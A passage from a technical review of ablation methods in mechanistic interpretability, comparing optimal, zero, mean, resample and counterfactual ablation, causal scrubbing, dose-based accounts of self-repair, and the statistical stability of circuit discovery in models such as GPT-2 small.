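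On sensible tasks, some pruned circuits worked differently from the original model. In the original model, one attention head attended mainly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every word, which still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names. Another node was active on male names in the original model, but after pruning it was active on female names, with the opposite sign.

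Drori also tested whether the circuits generalised like the model. The prompts had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is the pronoun for the first name. During pruning the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. He pruned one model 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits with low loss. Many of them had learned this wrong rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the original model was right on 81% of those prompts.

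Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation for the same loss. In hindsight, he thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. A commenter had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits than zero ablation. Choosing the replacement that gives the smallest circuit at a given loss can favour a misleading explanation, and Li and Janson count smaller circuits at the same loss in favour of optimal ablation.

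*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that keep a few components and replace everything else. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. Zero was the most favourable replacement, but for a reason that had nothing to do with the circuit: it also deleted the components that had been pushing against the prediction. (When the researchers ablated only the components they had identified as necessary, the three usual replacements agreed to within seven points.)

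The same problem occurs outside ablation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a tool that approximates a model's layers with simpler, more readable parts. In a toy model whose logic the researchers knew, the tool matched the output but wrongly represented a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations.

None of these results is about optimal ablation directly, and Li and Janson's loss partly protects against these problems. Drori's circuits only had to predict the right token, and on two of his three tasks they only had to choose between two tokens. Li and Janson's circuits have to match the full model's probabilities for every token, so they can't score better by being more confident than the model, and a circuit for nonsense would score badly.

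*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the most direct later test of optimal ablation, covered four circuits for IOI and four for the Python documentation task, and fitted constants using the same loss. Optimal ablation gave the highest agreement between circuit and model for all eight circuits on prompts that the model gets right, but for only one circuit on prompts that the model gets wrong. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit matched nearly all of the model's correct choices under optimal ablation, but only 10.0% of its errors, compared with 15.2% under mean ablation and 40.6% with activations from matched prompts.

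The last figure doesn't clearly favor matched prompts. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that makes more mistakes will reproduce more of the model's mistakes by accident, and the matched-prompt circuit also disagreed with the model on 8.8% of the prompts that the model got right. But the comparison shows that a fitted constant can improve a circuit's average score without making the circuit match the model more closely on individual prompts. The model errs on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so the average loss used for fitting depends little on whether the circuit preserves whatever causes those errors.

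Few other papers have tested optimal ablation. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) used Li and Janson's search and constants to prune transformers before translating them into RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble a transformer's. This shows that the method is practical, but not that it measures importance correctly. *Thinking Sparks!* left optimal ablation for future work, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* didn't use it.

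### Best-case and worst-case ablation

In response to Drori's results, the commenter who had warned about ablated nodes cancelling one another proposed reversing the aim of the test. In this version, the researcher first selects the nodes to keep. An adversary then chooses which of the other nodes to ablate and which to leave running, to make the loss as high as possible.

For a circuit $C$ with complement $\bar{C}$, the two tests measure

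$$\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_X\, L(M_{\bar{C}}(X, a), M(X)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{S \subseteq \bar{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_X\, L(M^{\setminus S}(X), M(X)).$$

The first is optimal ablation, where $a$ is the set of constants that replace the components outside the circuit. A low value means that *some* setting of those components lets the circuit reproduce the behaviour. In the second, $S$ is the set of components that the adversary replaces with zeros or means. A low value means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour *whichever* of the other components are ablated.

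In the gate example, the adversary would ablate $P$ and leave $G$ running. With zero ablation, the output is then always 0 and the loss is 5, so the false circuit $Q$ fails. The true circuit, $P$ and $G$, passes because ablating $Q$ changes nothing. Ablating the whole complement of $Q$ at once had hidden its failure, because zeroing $G$ offset the effect of zeroing $P$.

If the fitting worked, a large loss under optimal ablation is therefore strong evidence against a circuit, because the loss stays high even with the most helpful constants. A small loss is only weak evidence for the circuit. Under adversarial ablation, a small loss is strong evidence for the circuit, while a large loss is ambiguous. For single components, a clear gap under optimal ablation shows that the model uses the component's information about the prompt, but a gap near zero only shows that some constant can replace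 it.

An adversary can also be too strict. The commenter noted that it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, and so requires it to use the same ablations for a whole batch of prompts. Another problem arises if two components outside the circuit always cancel each other out, because the adversary can ruin the output by ablating one of them. A researcher who wants to know everything that keeps the model working would count that failure against the circuit, but one who wants to know where the answer comes from might not.

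## Are there other principled ways to choose or compare ablations?

Optimal ablation and the adversarial test both use the loss to choose what to do to a component. Researchers have also tried to derive the replacement from a hypothesis about the network, to agree on one replacement as a standard, and to measure all replacements on a common scale.

### Deriving the replacement from a hypothesis

A full explanation of a circuit includes which components matter and what each one computes. It therefore implies that some activations can be replaced without harming the network's performance. For example, if a component only signals whether two objects match, its activation on one matching pair should work as well as its activation on any other.

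*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses ablations to test a proposed explanation of a model's computation. The researcher draws one graph of the computation and one of the explanation, and states which parts correspond. An algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each component's activation with one from a random input. That input must give the component the same value under the explanation, unless the explanation treats the component as irrelevant, in which case it can be any input. The algorithm makes all these swaps in the same run, and if the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

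In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use a related operation, the interchange intervention. They run the network on a "base" input but set some activations to the values they have on a "source" input. Then they make the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm and check whether the outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

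Their example is a network that takes two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, square or pentagon. It should output True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The hypothesis is that one group of neurons, $P$, computes whether the first pair matches, another group, $Q$, does the same for the second pair, and later neurons compare the two results.

Take the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. We can now replace the activation of $Q$ in three ways:

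| Test | Where $Q$'s activation comes from | What should happen if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Resample ablation | Any input | The answer sometimes changes |
| Causal scrubbing | An input whose second pair also doesn't match | The answer stays False |
| Interchange intervention | Any input | The answer changes exactly when the algorithm's does |

Suppose the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Its second pair matches, so after an interchange intervention both $P$ and $Q$ indicate a match, and the algorithm outputs True. The network outputs False on each input alone, so True is a specific prediction that many wrong hypotheses would miss.

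If all inputs are equally likely, a third of pairs match, and a random source flips $Q$'s signal in 4/9 of cases. Resample ablation would therefore lower the network's accuracy to 56%. An interchange intervention changes the network's answers in the same way, but the network scores 100% because the algorithm's answers change in the same cases. The two methods intervene on the network identically and differ only in what they compare its answers with.

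Geiger and colleagues set this network's weights by hand so that it implements the algorithm. They checked every combination of a base with one source (6,561) and with two sources (531,441), and the network always matched the algorithm. When a network is trained on the same task instead, its weights alone don't show whether it uses the algorithm. The researchers first had to learn a rotation of the trained network's activations that separates the relevant signals.

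Zeros and averages don't fit this kind of test because the hypothesized algorithm has values for "match" and "no match", but none for an activation halfway between them. It makes no prediction about what the network should do with such an activation. Geiger and colleagues therefore define the correspondence only for activations that some input produces.

They can still describe an ordinary ablation as an algorithm with an on/off switch in their framework, but the researcher then has to state what the model should do when the switch is off. For the sports-players circuit, the researcher would have to decide beforehand whether a model without the athlete's sport should guess at random, as it did under mean ablation, or give another athlete's sport. Even a successful test of this kind shows only that the model uses a concept, and leaves open how.

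### What does "this component doesn't matter" mean?

Redwood Research bases its case for resampling on what people mean when they call a component unimportant. They usually mean that the component carries no relevant information about the current input. They rarely mean that later components would work with any number in its place, however large, because those components may still rely on the general distribution of its activations. Resampling preserves this distribution and breaks only the link to the input.

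Resampling is well suited to testing whether a component is irrelevant. If the component carries nothing relevant, replacing its activation should do no harm, even if the replacement carries false information. If it does harm, the hypothesis is wrong. But the size of the damage is a poor measure of how well the model could do without the component, because, as Li and Janson would object, the resampled activation can give the model false information.

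The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model trained with dropout that normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2. If dropout switches off M2, another module, M3, takes over and does almost as well. Zero-ablating M2 therefore barely reduces performance, whereas resampling M2 leaves M3 inactive and reduces performance a lot. Redwood Research take this as a reason to distrust zero ablation, because M2 is clearly part of how the intact model works.

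Li and Janson accepted zero ablation for networks trained with dropout. Given the question they were asking, they would be right about this example too, because the model can do well without M2. Both sides can agree on everything that happens inside this model and still disagree about whether "importance" refers to what the model normally uses or to what it needs to do well.

The same appendix describes a regression model that happens to give larger answers when one module is fixed at its mean. This mean ablation makes the module look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high and harmful on data where it usually guesses too low, even though the module is irrelevant to the task.

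### What the hypothesis leaves open

Causal scrubbing leaves open how to resample the parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If there are four such parts, they could all take their activations from one input, or each could use a different one. Separate inputs break more of the correlations between the parts, so they make the test stricter. The appendix describes both as reasonable experiments for "subtly different hypotheses". By default, parts that feed into the same important component share an input.

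The dataset limits which hypotheses the test can distinguish. Suppose the only matching pairs in the shapes task's data were pairs of triangles. "These two shapes match" and "these are both triangles" would then permit the same swaps, so both hypotheses would get the same score. Distinguishing them would require an input with a matching pair of squares or pentagons.

Scores also depend on how specific a hypothesis is. A hypothesis that says only that the network computes its output from its input permits no swap that could lower the score. Redwood Research tested more specific hypotheses on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They scaled the loss so that the intact model scores 100% and shuffling the correct labels gives 0%. One hypothesis about which heads matter and how some of them work recovered 88%, and another, which described a different head, recovered 84%.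 The two together recovered 72%. The combined hypothesis had more ways to fail because it allowed more swaps, with activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run.

Redwood Research also used the method to improve a hypothesis about induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. The textbook account recovered 35% of a two-layer model's performance. After the researchers revised the hypothesis to let information travel by several more routes, it recovered 86%. This is a good use of the score, because each revision added something specific that was missing from the previous version.

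The 86% score is harder to interpret by itself. Some months later, one of the authors wrote in the comments that their biggest regret about the work was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. A score of 95% would have made them sympathetic to the claim that an explanation was basically correct. With lower scores, they couldn't tell whether an explanation was mostly right with small gaps or too incomplete to be useful. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

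A high score can also be misleading. Leaving out heads that push against the right answer, like the two in the IOI circuit, can raise performance and hide an explanation's other gaps. Independent resampling can also remove a correlation that was hurting the model. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on synthetic graphs with known structure. The method recognised correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but it also had limitations.

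Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure the similarity of two outputs, how often to try each intervention, and whether to report an average or another statistic, such as the worst case. They do so because safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs, while a rough one is enough for others.

A researcher who uses either method still chooses the question, but has to write it down precisely enough for a program to work out the permitted replacements. Two researchers with the same hypothesis, dataset and settings would run the same test.

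### Making one ablation the standard

Someone still searching for a circuit usually has no hypothesis detailed enough to derive a replacement from, but they could follow a convention instead. The best-practice papers favour counterfactual ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it mainly because it gives control over which feature changes, but also because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal activations than zero or mean ablation does. Gaussian noise has the further problem that, at slightly below the usual level, it may not corrupt enough to stop the model from recovering the right answer.

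Zhang and Nanda add that the second prompt is a valid prompt with its own answer. The researcher can therefore measure how far the model moves from one answer towards the other. Noise doesn't provide a natural wrong answer to compare against.

But "use a matched prompt" is not yet a convention, because there are many ways to match. Heimersheim and Nanda list several for the IOI sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives something away:

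| Names in the second prompt | What the swap traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Which names appear |
| John and Mary … Mary | The name and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Alice | Features specific to IOI, such as the repetition of a name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

They advise using small changes to narrow down what each component tracks while exploring, and a wide range of changes when confirming a circuit. A standard for comparing circuits therefore has to specify the pairs of prompts as well as the type of ablation.

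*MIB* does this for four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each example has a fixed set of counterfactual prompts, so everyone who evaluates a circuit inserts activations from the same source. *MIB* gives two reasons: components take only values they would have on a real input, and the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task, a point it takes from Miller and colleagues. For instance, if a random name replaces one of the names in an IOI prompt, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over that random name.

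They also fix how to calculate faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the two prompts, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. Wang and colleagues' percentage did not use the fully ablated model as a baseline.

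The designers calculate $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways. Circuits do well on the first summary if they perform the task well, and on the second if $f$ stays close to 1. The second therefore penalises circuits for leaving out components that hinder the model. Earlier studies often mixed these two aims under the name "faithfulness".

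Using the same ablation makes search methods much easier to compare. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a gradient-based search scored 0.03, close to a perfect match, when it selected edges, and 0.36, a worse match, when it selected whole nodes. The ablation, prompts and metric were the same for both, so the gap comes from what each search selects. If the scores had come from two papers that used different replacement values, we couldn't tell whether those values had caused the gap.

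A shared standard can still favour some methods unfairly. The edge search scored better with counterfactual ablation than with mean ablation on ten of eleven combinations of task and language model, and the two methods tied on the other. But the test also used counterfactual ablation, so we can't conclude from these scores that a matched prompt is a better replacement than the mean.

Computing time also limits the comparison. The designers found optimal ablation too slow for larger models and applied it only to their small ones. A method that researchers can't run on the models they care about won't work as a default, but this is an argument about convenience, not theoretical merit.

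The fixed prompts also limit what a high score can show. For some of the science questions, the second prompt differs only in the letters or order of the options, so answering either one requires the same scientific fact. Components outside the circuit take their activations from the second prompt, so those that recall this fact could still supply it. A circuit could therefore score well on these pairs without including those components. *MIB*'s designers chose the causal question for its users when they wrote the prompts.

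### Measuring every replacement as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues compare ablations without choosing one as the standard. They start with two matched prompts and a component whose activation is a single number. If the activation is $a(x)$ on the current prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner, the midpoint and the contrast are

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a "dose" of

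$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer indicates which prompt the model is reading. A dose of −1 replaces it with its value on the partner prompt, which is an ordinary counterfactual swap.

Take component $A$ from the earlier example, which is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, in a model that outputs $A^2$. The midpoint is 2. On the first prompt the contrast is $1 - 3 = -2$, so inserting zero gives $2(2 - 0)/(-2) = -2$. On the second prompt the contrast is $+2$, and the dose is $+2$. The other replacements work out as follows:

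| Replacement for $A$ | Dose when $A = 3$ | Dose when $A = 1$ | Average loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | +2 | 41 |
| Mean, 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Resample, 1 or 3 | −1 or +1 | +1 or −1 | 32 |
| Counterfactual swap | −1 | −1 | 64 |
| Best constant, $\sqrt{5}$ | +0.24 | −0.24 | 16 |

Zero ablation has opposite effects on the two prompts. It moves the first prompt's activation toward and past its partner's value, but moves the second prompt's activation further from its partner's value, which exaggerates the difference between the prompts instead of removing it.

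The table also shows that the scale doesn't identify a correct replacement. The best constant gives doses slightly off zero because the model squares its input, although a dose of 0 seems the natural way to remove a signal. Someone who wants the lowest loss would therefore insert different values from someone who wants to remove the contrast, and the doses show how far apart those values are.

### Self-repair as a coupling that was already there

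Ahmad and colleagues used the scale to study self-repair. They asked four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that made a different claim about the same subject. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

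They set the core to different doses and measured how much other parts of the network, such as single neurons, then contributed to the verdict. Between doses of −1 and +1, they describe the contribution of a part $r$ with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the part responds to the core. One neuron in Gemma has a slope of −0.727 and, for true statements, an intercept of −0.332. This neuron lowers the margin for the right answer by about 1.06 in the intact model, where the dose is +1, and by 0.33 at a dose of 0. At a dose of −1, it raises the margin by 0.40.

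Ahmad and colleagues call this neuron a "counterweight" because it was already opposing the core before the ablation, and its opposition weakened as the core's signal did. On their account, self-repair needs no mechanism that detects a missing component and switches on a replacement. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models might say that the neuron compensated for the damage.

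Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, which Ahmad and colleagues count as following the law. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were "relays", which lose strength along with the core. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

That is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error at the half doses. Ahmad and colleagues consider the curvature small because allowing for it hardly changed the slopes.

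A second test used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The core was two of the three name movers, and each prompt's partner had the two names swapped. A change to the core can reach ten of the circuit's heads, which lie in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of those seven were backup name movers. Two barely responded. The tenth had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled another head linking it to the core.

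The largest slope, −0.886, belonged to a head that normally pushes against the correct name. It was more than twice the slopes of the other six heads combined. The main response in this experiment was that this head opposed the correct name less, whereas self-repair in this circuit is usually explained by backup heads taking over the name movers' job.

On this account, an ablation can have a small effect even when the component contributes a lot, because removing the component's signal also releases whatever was opposing it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost signal, so the ablation showed only about 30% of the loss. Both measurements are valid, but the 30% is the net effect of the removal on the model, while the full loss is what the component was contributing.

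### How far does the dose account reach?

Most of the evidence comes from one task, in which the researchers read the verdict from a single token. They also chose directions partly for their effect of raising or lowering readable words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. The evidence doesn't rule out real switching either. A component could have no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, like the unused route in the gate example.

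Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. Common ablations often fall outside the range where the line fits. When the two IOI name movers were mean-ablated, the median dose was near 0 for both, but 40% of prompt pairs fell outside the range for one head and 8% for the other. The dose is divided by the contrast between a pair's activations, so it can be very large when those activations are close together.

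Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that dose differences may also explain why automated circuit searches give different results under different ablations, but they haven't tested this. Circuit studies usually replace many whole vectors at once, and most replacement vectors don't lie on the line between the activations from two prompts, so a single dose can't describe them.

The scale also depends on the choice of partner. If we pair the Mary and John sentence with a version that exchanges the names, the contrast concerns which name is the answer. With a sentence about three unrelated people as the partner, the contrast also includes whether a name repeats. The same replacement value would usually give a different dose with each partner.

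The dose is undefined for some of what ablations remove. Component $B$ in the earlier example never varies, so its contrast is zero and the formula would divide by zero, even though the output needs its constant contribution. A researcher therefore can't use the dose scale to find out what supplies that constant.

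## How much of the disagreement is noise or error?

Someone who believes there is one correct ablation can attribute much of the disagreement to noise and error rather than to different causal questions. Researchers often test circuits on a few hundred prompts and estimate averages from even fewer, and their code can contain mistakes. On this view, more data and correct code would make most of the results agree.

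We can check case by case whether a disagreement is noise or error. Sampling noise shrinks as the researcher adds prompts. A difference of estimand doesn't, because each method converges to a different value. An artefact also persists however much data the researcher adds, but the resulting value doesn't measure anything that anyone wanted to know.

### What more prompts can settle

In the earlier example, component $A$ is 1 or 3 and the model outputs $A^2$. The loss gap is exactly 17 under mean ablation and 32 under resample ablation, but the loss on a single prompt is 9 or 25 under mean ablation and 0 or 64 under resample ablation. The table shows the average result a researcher would get, ± the standard error.

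| Prompts | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 ± 4 | 32 ± 16 |
| 100 | 17 ± 0.8 | 32 ± 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 17 ± 0.08 | 32 ± 0.32 |

A researcher could easily get the order of the two methods wrong with four prompts, but the gap of 15 is unmistakable with 10,000, and more prompts won't close it.

A gap that remains could still be an artefact, so it must also meet the earlier criterion of being predictable from the two causal questions alone.

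### How many prompts went into the 87%?

The 87% score for the IOI circuit depends on both the IOI prompts used to test the circuit and the ABC prompts used to compute the averages. The score rises with the number of ABC prompts, and Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% with only about four. They suspect this is because the public IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates.

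A small reference sample makes the score consistently low, not just erratic, because mean ablation becomes more like resample ablation as the number of reference prompts falls. With one reference prompt the two methods are the same, since the "average" is just that prompt's activation. In the $A^2$ example, the expected loss gap is 32 with one reference prompt, 24.5 with two, 20.7 with four, and 17 in the limit. Miller and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for IOI, that averages over a few prompts push the model towards particular wrong answers, while averages over many mostly remove information. Using too few reference prompts therefore hides part of the real difference between mean and resample ablation.

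Miller and colleagues also found two effects that more data would not remove. The circuit scored systematically higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second ("Mary and John … John"). Scores also varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of up to 50%. Testing more prompts gives a more precise average but doesn't reduce this spread. Because the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, they want researchers to report the worst case as well.

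### Two ways to average two prompts

The same measurements can also give different scores depending on when the researcher divides. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are as follows:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a percentage of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |

The circuit and the model both average 2.05, so the ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the two percentages is 344%. If the model's value on the second prompt were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the ratio of the averages would rise only to 105%, while the average of the percentages would drop to −256%.

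Adding more prompts doesn't necessarily help here, because the average percentage may never converge if the model's preference can come arbitrarily close to zero.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that the extreme scores on single prompts are mostly harmless. The worst scores came from prompts where the model's output differed little between the clean and corrupted versions, so dividing by that small difference made a modest error look enormous. This explains scores in the tens of thousands of percent better than it explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

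Division by a small number can also make the score for a whole dataset unreliable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates a noise floor by resampling a test set of 200 prompts twice and comparing the two scores for the same circuit. In one task for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the fully ablated model scored almost as high as the intact one, so the divisor was small. The noise floor was about 122 percentage points, so even a 100-point difference between two ablations would have been within the noise.

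### Circuit discovery as estimation

The fullest statement of the noise view comes from Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They define the importance of an edge $e$ as

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\big[S(e, x, x')\big],$$

where $S$ is the change in the output on prompt $x$ when the edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt $x'$. A circuit search estimates $\mu_e$ by averaging over a finite set of prompts, and then applies some rule to choose which edges to keep. A small error in the average can push an edge across the cut-off.

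They first computed $S$ exactly for every edge and prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. They then estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients instead of ablating each edge. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's effect is volatile rather than fixed, but the average can be reliable even when the effect varies between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, so only edges close to the cut-off should be in doubt. The gradient method is more worrying because using more prompts would not remove any consistent error in its estimates.

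They measured stability by rerunning the search on altered data and computing the Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. They used GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. They did not run the paraphrasing test on the subject–verb agreement task, so the last column averages their figures over only the five model–task pairs included in all three tests.

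| Change to the data | Mean overlap, all results | Mean overlap, same five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (redraw prompts from the same dataset, with repeats) | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The low bootstrap figure is strange because a bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh samples of the same size, so it should give about the same overlap as new datasets. On IOI, circuits for the Llama model without instruction tuning disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts after bootstrapping but on only 15% with new datasets. Something besides random sampling probably differed, perhaps the size of the datasets, so 0.561 isn't a clean measure of sampling noise.

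Better estimators can remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues improved a gradient method that moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Their version weights each step's gradient by how far the activation moved in that step, whereas the older version weights all steps equally. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the new version's circuits overlapped about as much as the older version's or more, and were about as faithful.

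Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, keep only edges whose scores have a consistent sign across bootstrap samples. This filter is sensible, but they calculate their confidence interval by dividing the spread between samples by the square root of the number of samples. The interval therefore narrows as they run more resamples, even without new prompts, so it understates how much a score could change on new data.

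### Is a change of counterfactual a kind of variance?

Méloux and colleagues count both variance and a lack of robustness as instability. Variance comes from the sample of prompts, while a lack of robustness comes from the researcher's choices, including the choice of counterfactual, which replaces the clean activation.

Some of their comparisons change only the replacement activations. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, switching from corrupted-prompt activations to mean activations produced circuits that overlapped by 0.571 on predicting a later year, but by 0.960 on subject–verb agreement. Changing the gradient method while keeping the replacement fixed lowered the overlap on the agreement task to 0.536. The gradient method therefore mattered far more than the replacement on that task.

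They also added Gaussian noise to the token vectors and found different circuits at different noise strengths. They acknowledge that varying the strength changes "the experimental question", because small and large disturbances may depend on different components. Yet they also present the differences as evidence that circuits are unstable.

Whether it is instability depends on the target. In the formula for $\mu_e$, the average runs over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. If $q$ is the rule for choosing the counterfactual, each rule has its own target, $\mu_e(q)$. If we pool several rules, the total variance splits into two parts:

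$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid q)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mu_e(q)\big).$$

The first part is the variation within each experiment, and averaging over more prompts reduces the error it causes. The second part is the difference between the targets, and using more prompts only makes the estimate of it more precise. For component $A$, the five ablations have loss gaps of 41, 17, 32, 64 and 16. Pooling them gives an average of 34 and a standard deviation of about 18. More prompts would not reduce that standard deviation, and it is hard to think of a question we could answer with the average.

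Méloux and colleagues are right that a circuit depends on how the researcher looks for it, but they call all of this dependence "variance", which mixes error with changes in the question being asked. They do separate the instability they measure from "non-identifiability", where several circuits would fit the evidence even with infinite data. They also tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. That threshold is reasonable for resampled prompts, but extending it to a change of counterfactual would be a mistake, because two different circuits may then both be correct, as in X-Proportion.

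### Can different circuits be one mechanism?

Low overlap between circuits can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a prompt lists random words and then repeats the first few, and the model has to supply the next word in the list. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three circuit searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

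In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. This low overlap doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words differently. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample from the same band, it was 99.0–101.7% as accurate as on its own sample. Edges that the search had selected for only one band helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions gave nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

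They also checked that their tests could find a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six, the tests detected different circuits that also behaved differently.

Even if more data removed all the noise, it might not produce a unique circuit. Suppose either of two edges is enough for the right output. A search that removes edges one at a time can drop either edge, but then has to keep the other. Which edge it drops depends on the order in which it tests the edges, even with unlimited prompts. Both circuits are correct, so a researcher should compare how they perform on the same prompts as well as which edges they contain.

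Makou and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute a small advantage of the band-specific edges to resampling. With resample ablation, these edges improved accuracy by about 0.02 more on their own band than on the others, and under zero ablation this advantage disappeared. But in the three largest models, the edges added at most 0.004 to accuracy on any band under zero ablation, which left almost no room for an advantage. Mean ablation gave a larger advantage in these models, 0.05–0.07, although it wasn't statistically significant. The best support for their explanation comes from the 160-million-parameter model, where the edges added 0.127 under zero ablation both on their own band and on the others.

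Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the wording of prompts, which is that different templates activate different circuits. They found circuits for individual subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. These circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. An overlap near zero is more striking than the values in the Pythia models, but the evidence for two mechanisms would be stronger if circuits from one group also failed on the other group's prompts.

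### An error that repeats

The faulty head ablation in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* is an artefact that more data could not fix, because the code applies the ablation after the layer has mixed its heads' outputs together.

Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 1 and 2, and mixes these into their sum and difference, $(3, -1)$. Removing the first head before the mixing gives $(2, -2)$. Setting the first number to zero after the mixing instead gives $(0, -1)$, which deletes part of the second head's contribution and leaves part of the first head's in place.

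With the corrected code, sampling noise was small. The study ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 copying prompts and again on another 100, and the two rankings correlated at 0.974. The faulty code would presumably give a repeatable ranking too, so a high correlation can't show that the experiment ablated the right thing.

It also does not show that the heads matter more than others would. The study therefore selected five heads using the first half of the prompts and tested them on the second half. Ablating them lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.412. The average drop was 0.029 for five random heads and 0.051 for five other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws produced as large a drop as the selected heads.

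The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was weaker. Ablating them hurt copying by 0.139 more than arithmetic, compared with 0.011 for random heads ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run with 500 prompts, the difference fell to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$), so sampling noise may have produced much of the first result.

The metric can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On copying it was right 99.5% of the time, and an ablation could reduce its confidence without changing its top answer. Two ablations might therefore seem to agree only because their difference doesn't show up in accuracy. Log probability still changes in both cases, which is why the study used it to select heads. The comparison under zero ablation in the larger Pythia models has a similar floor problem.

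### Activations the model never produces

An ablation can be implemented correctly and still put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Li and Janson observe that almost any internal replacement can do this.

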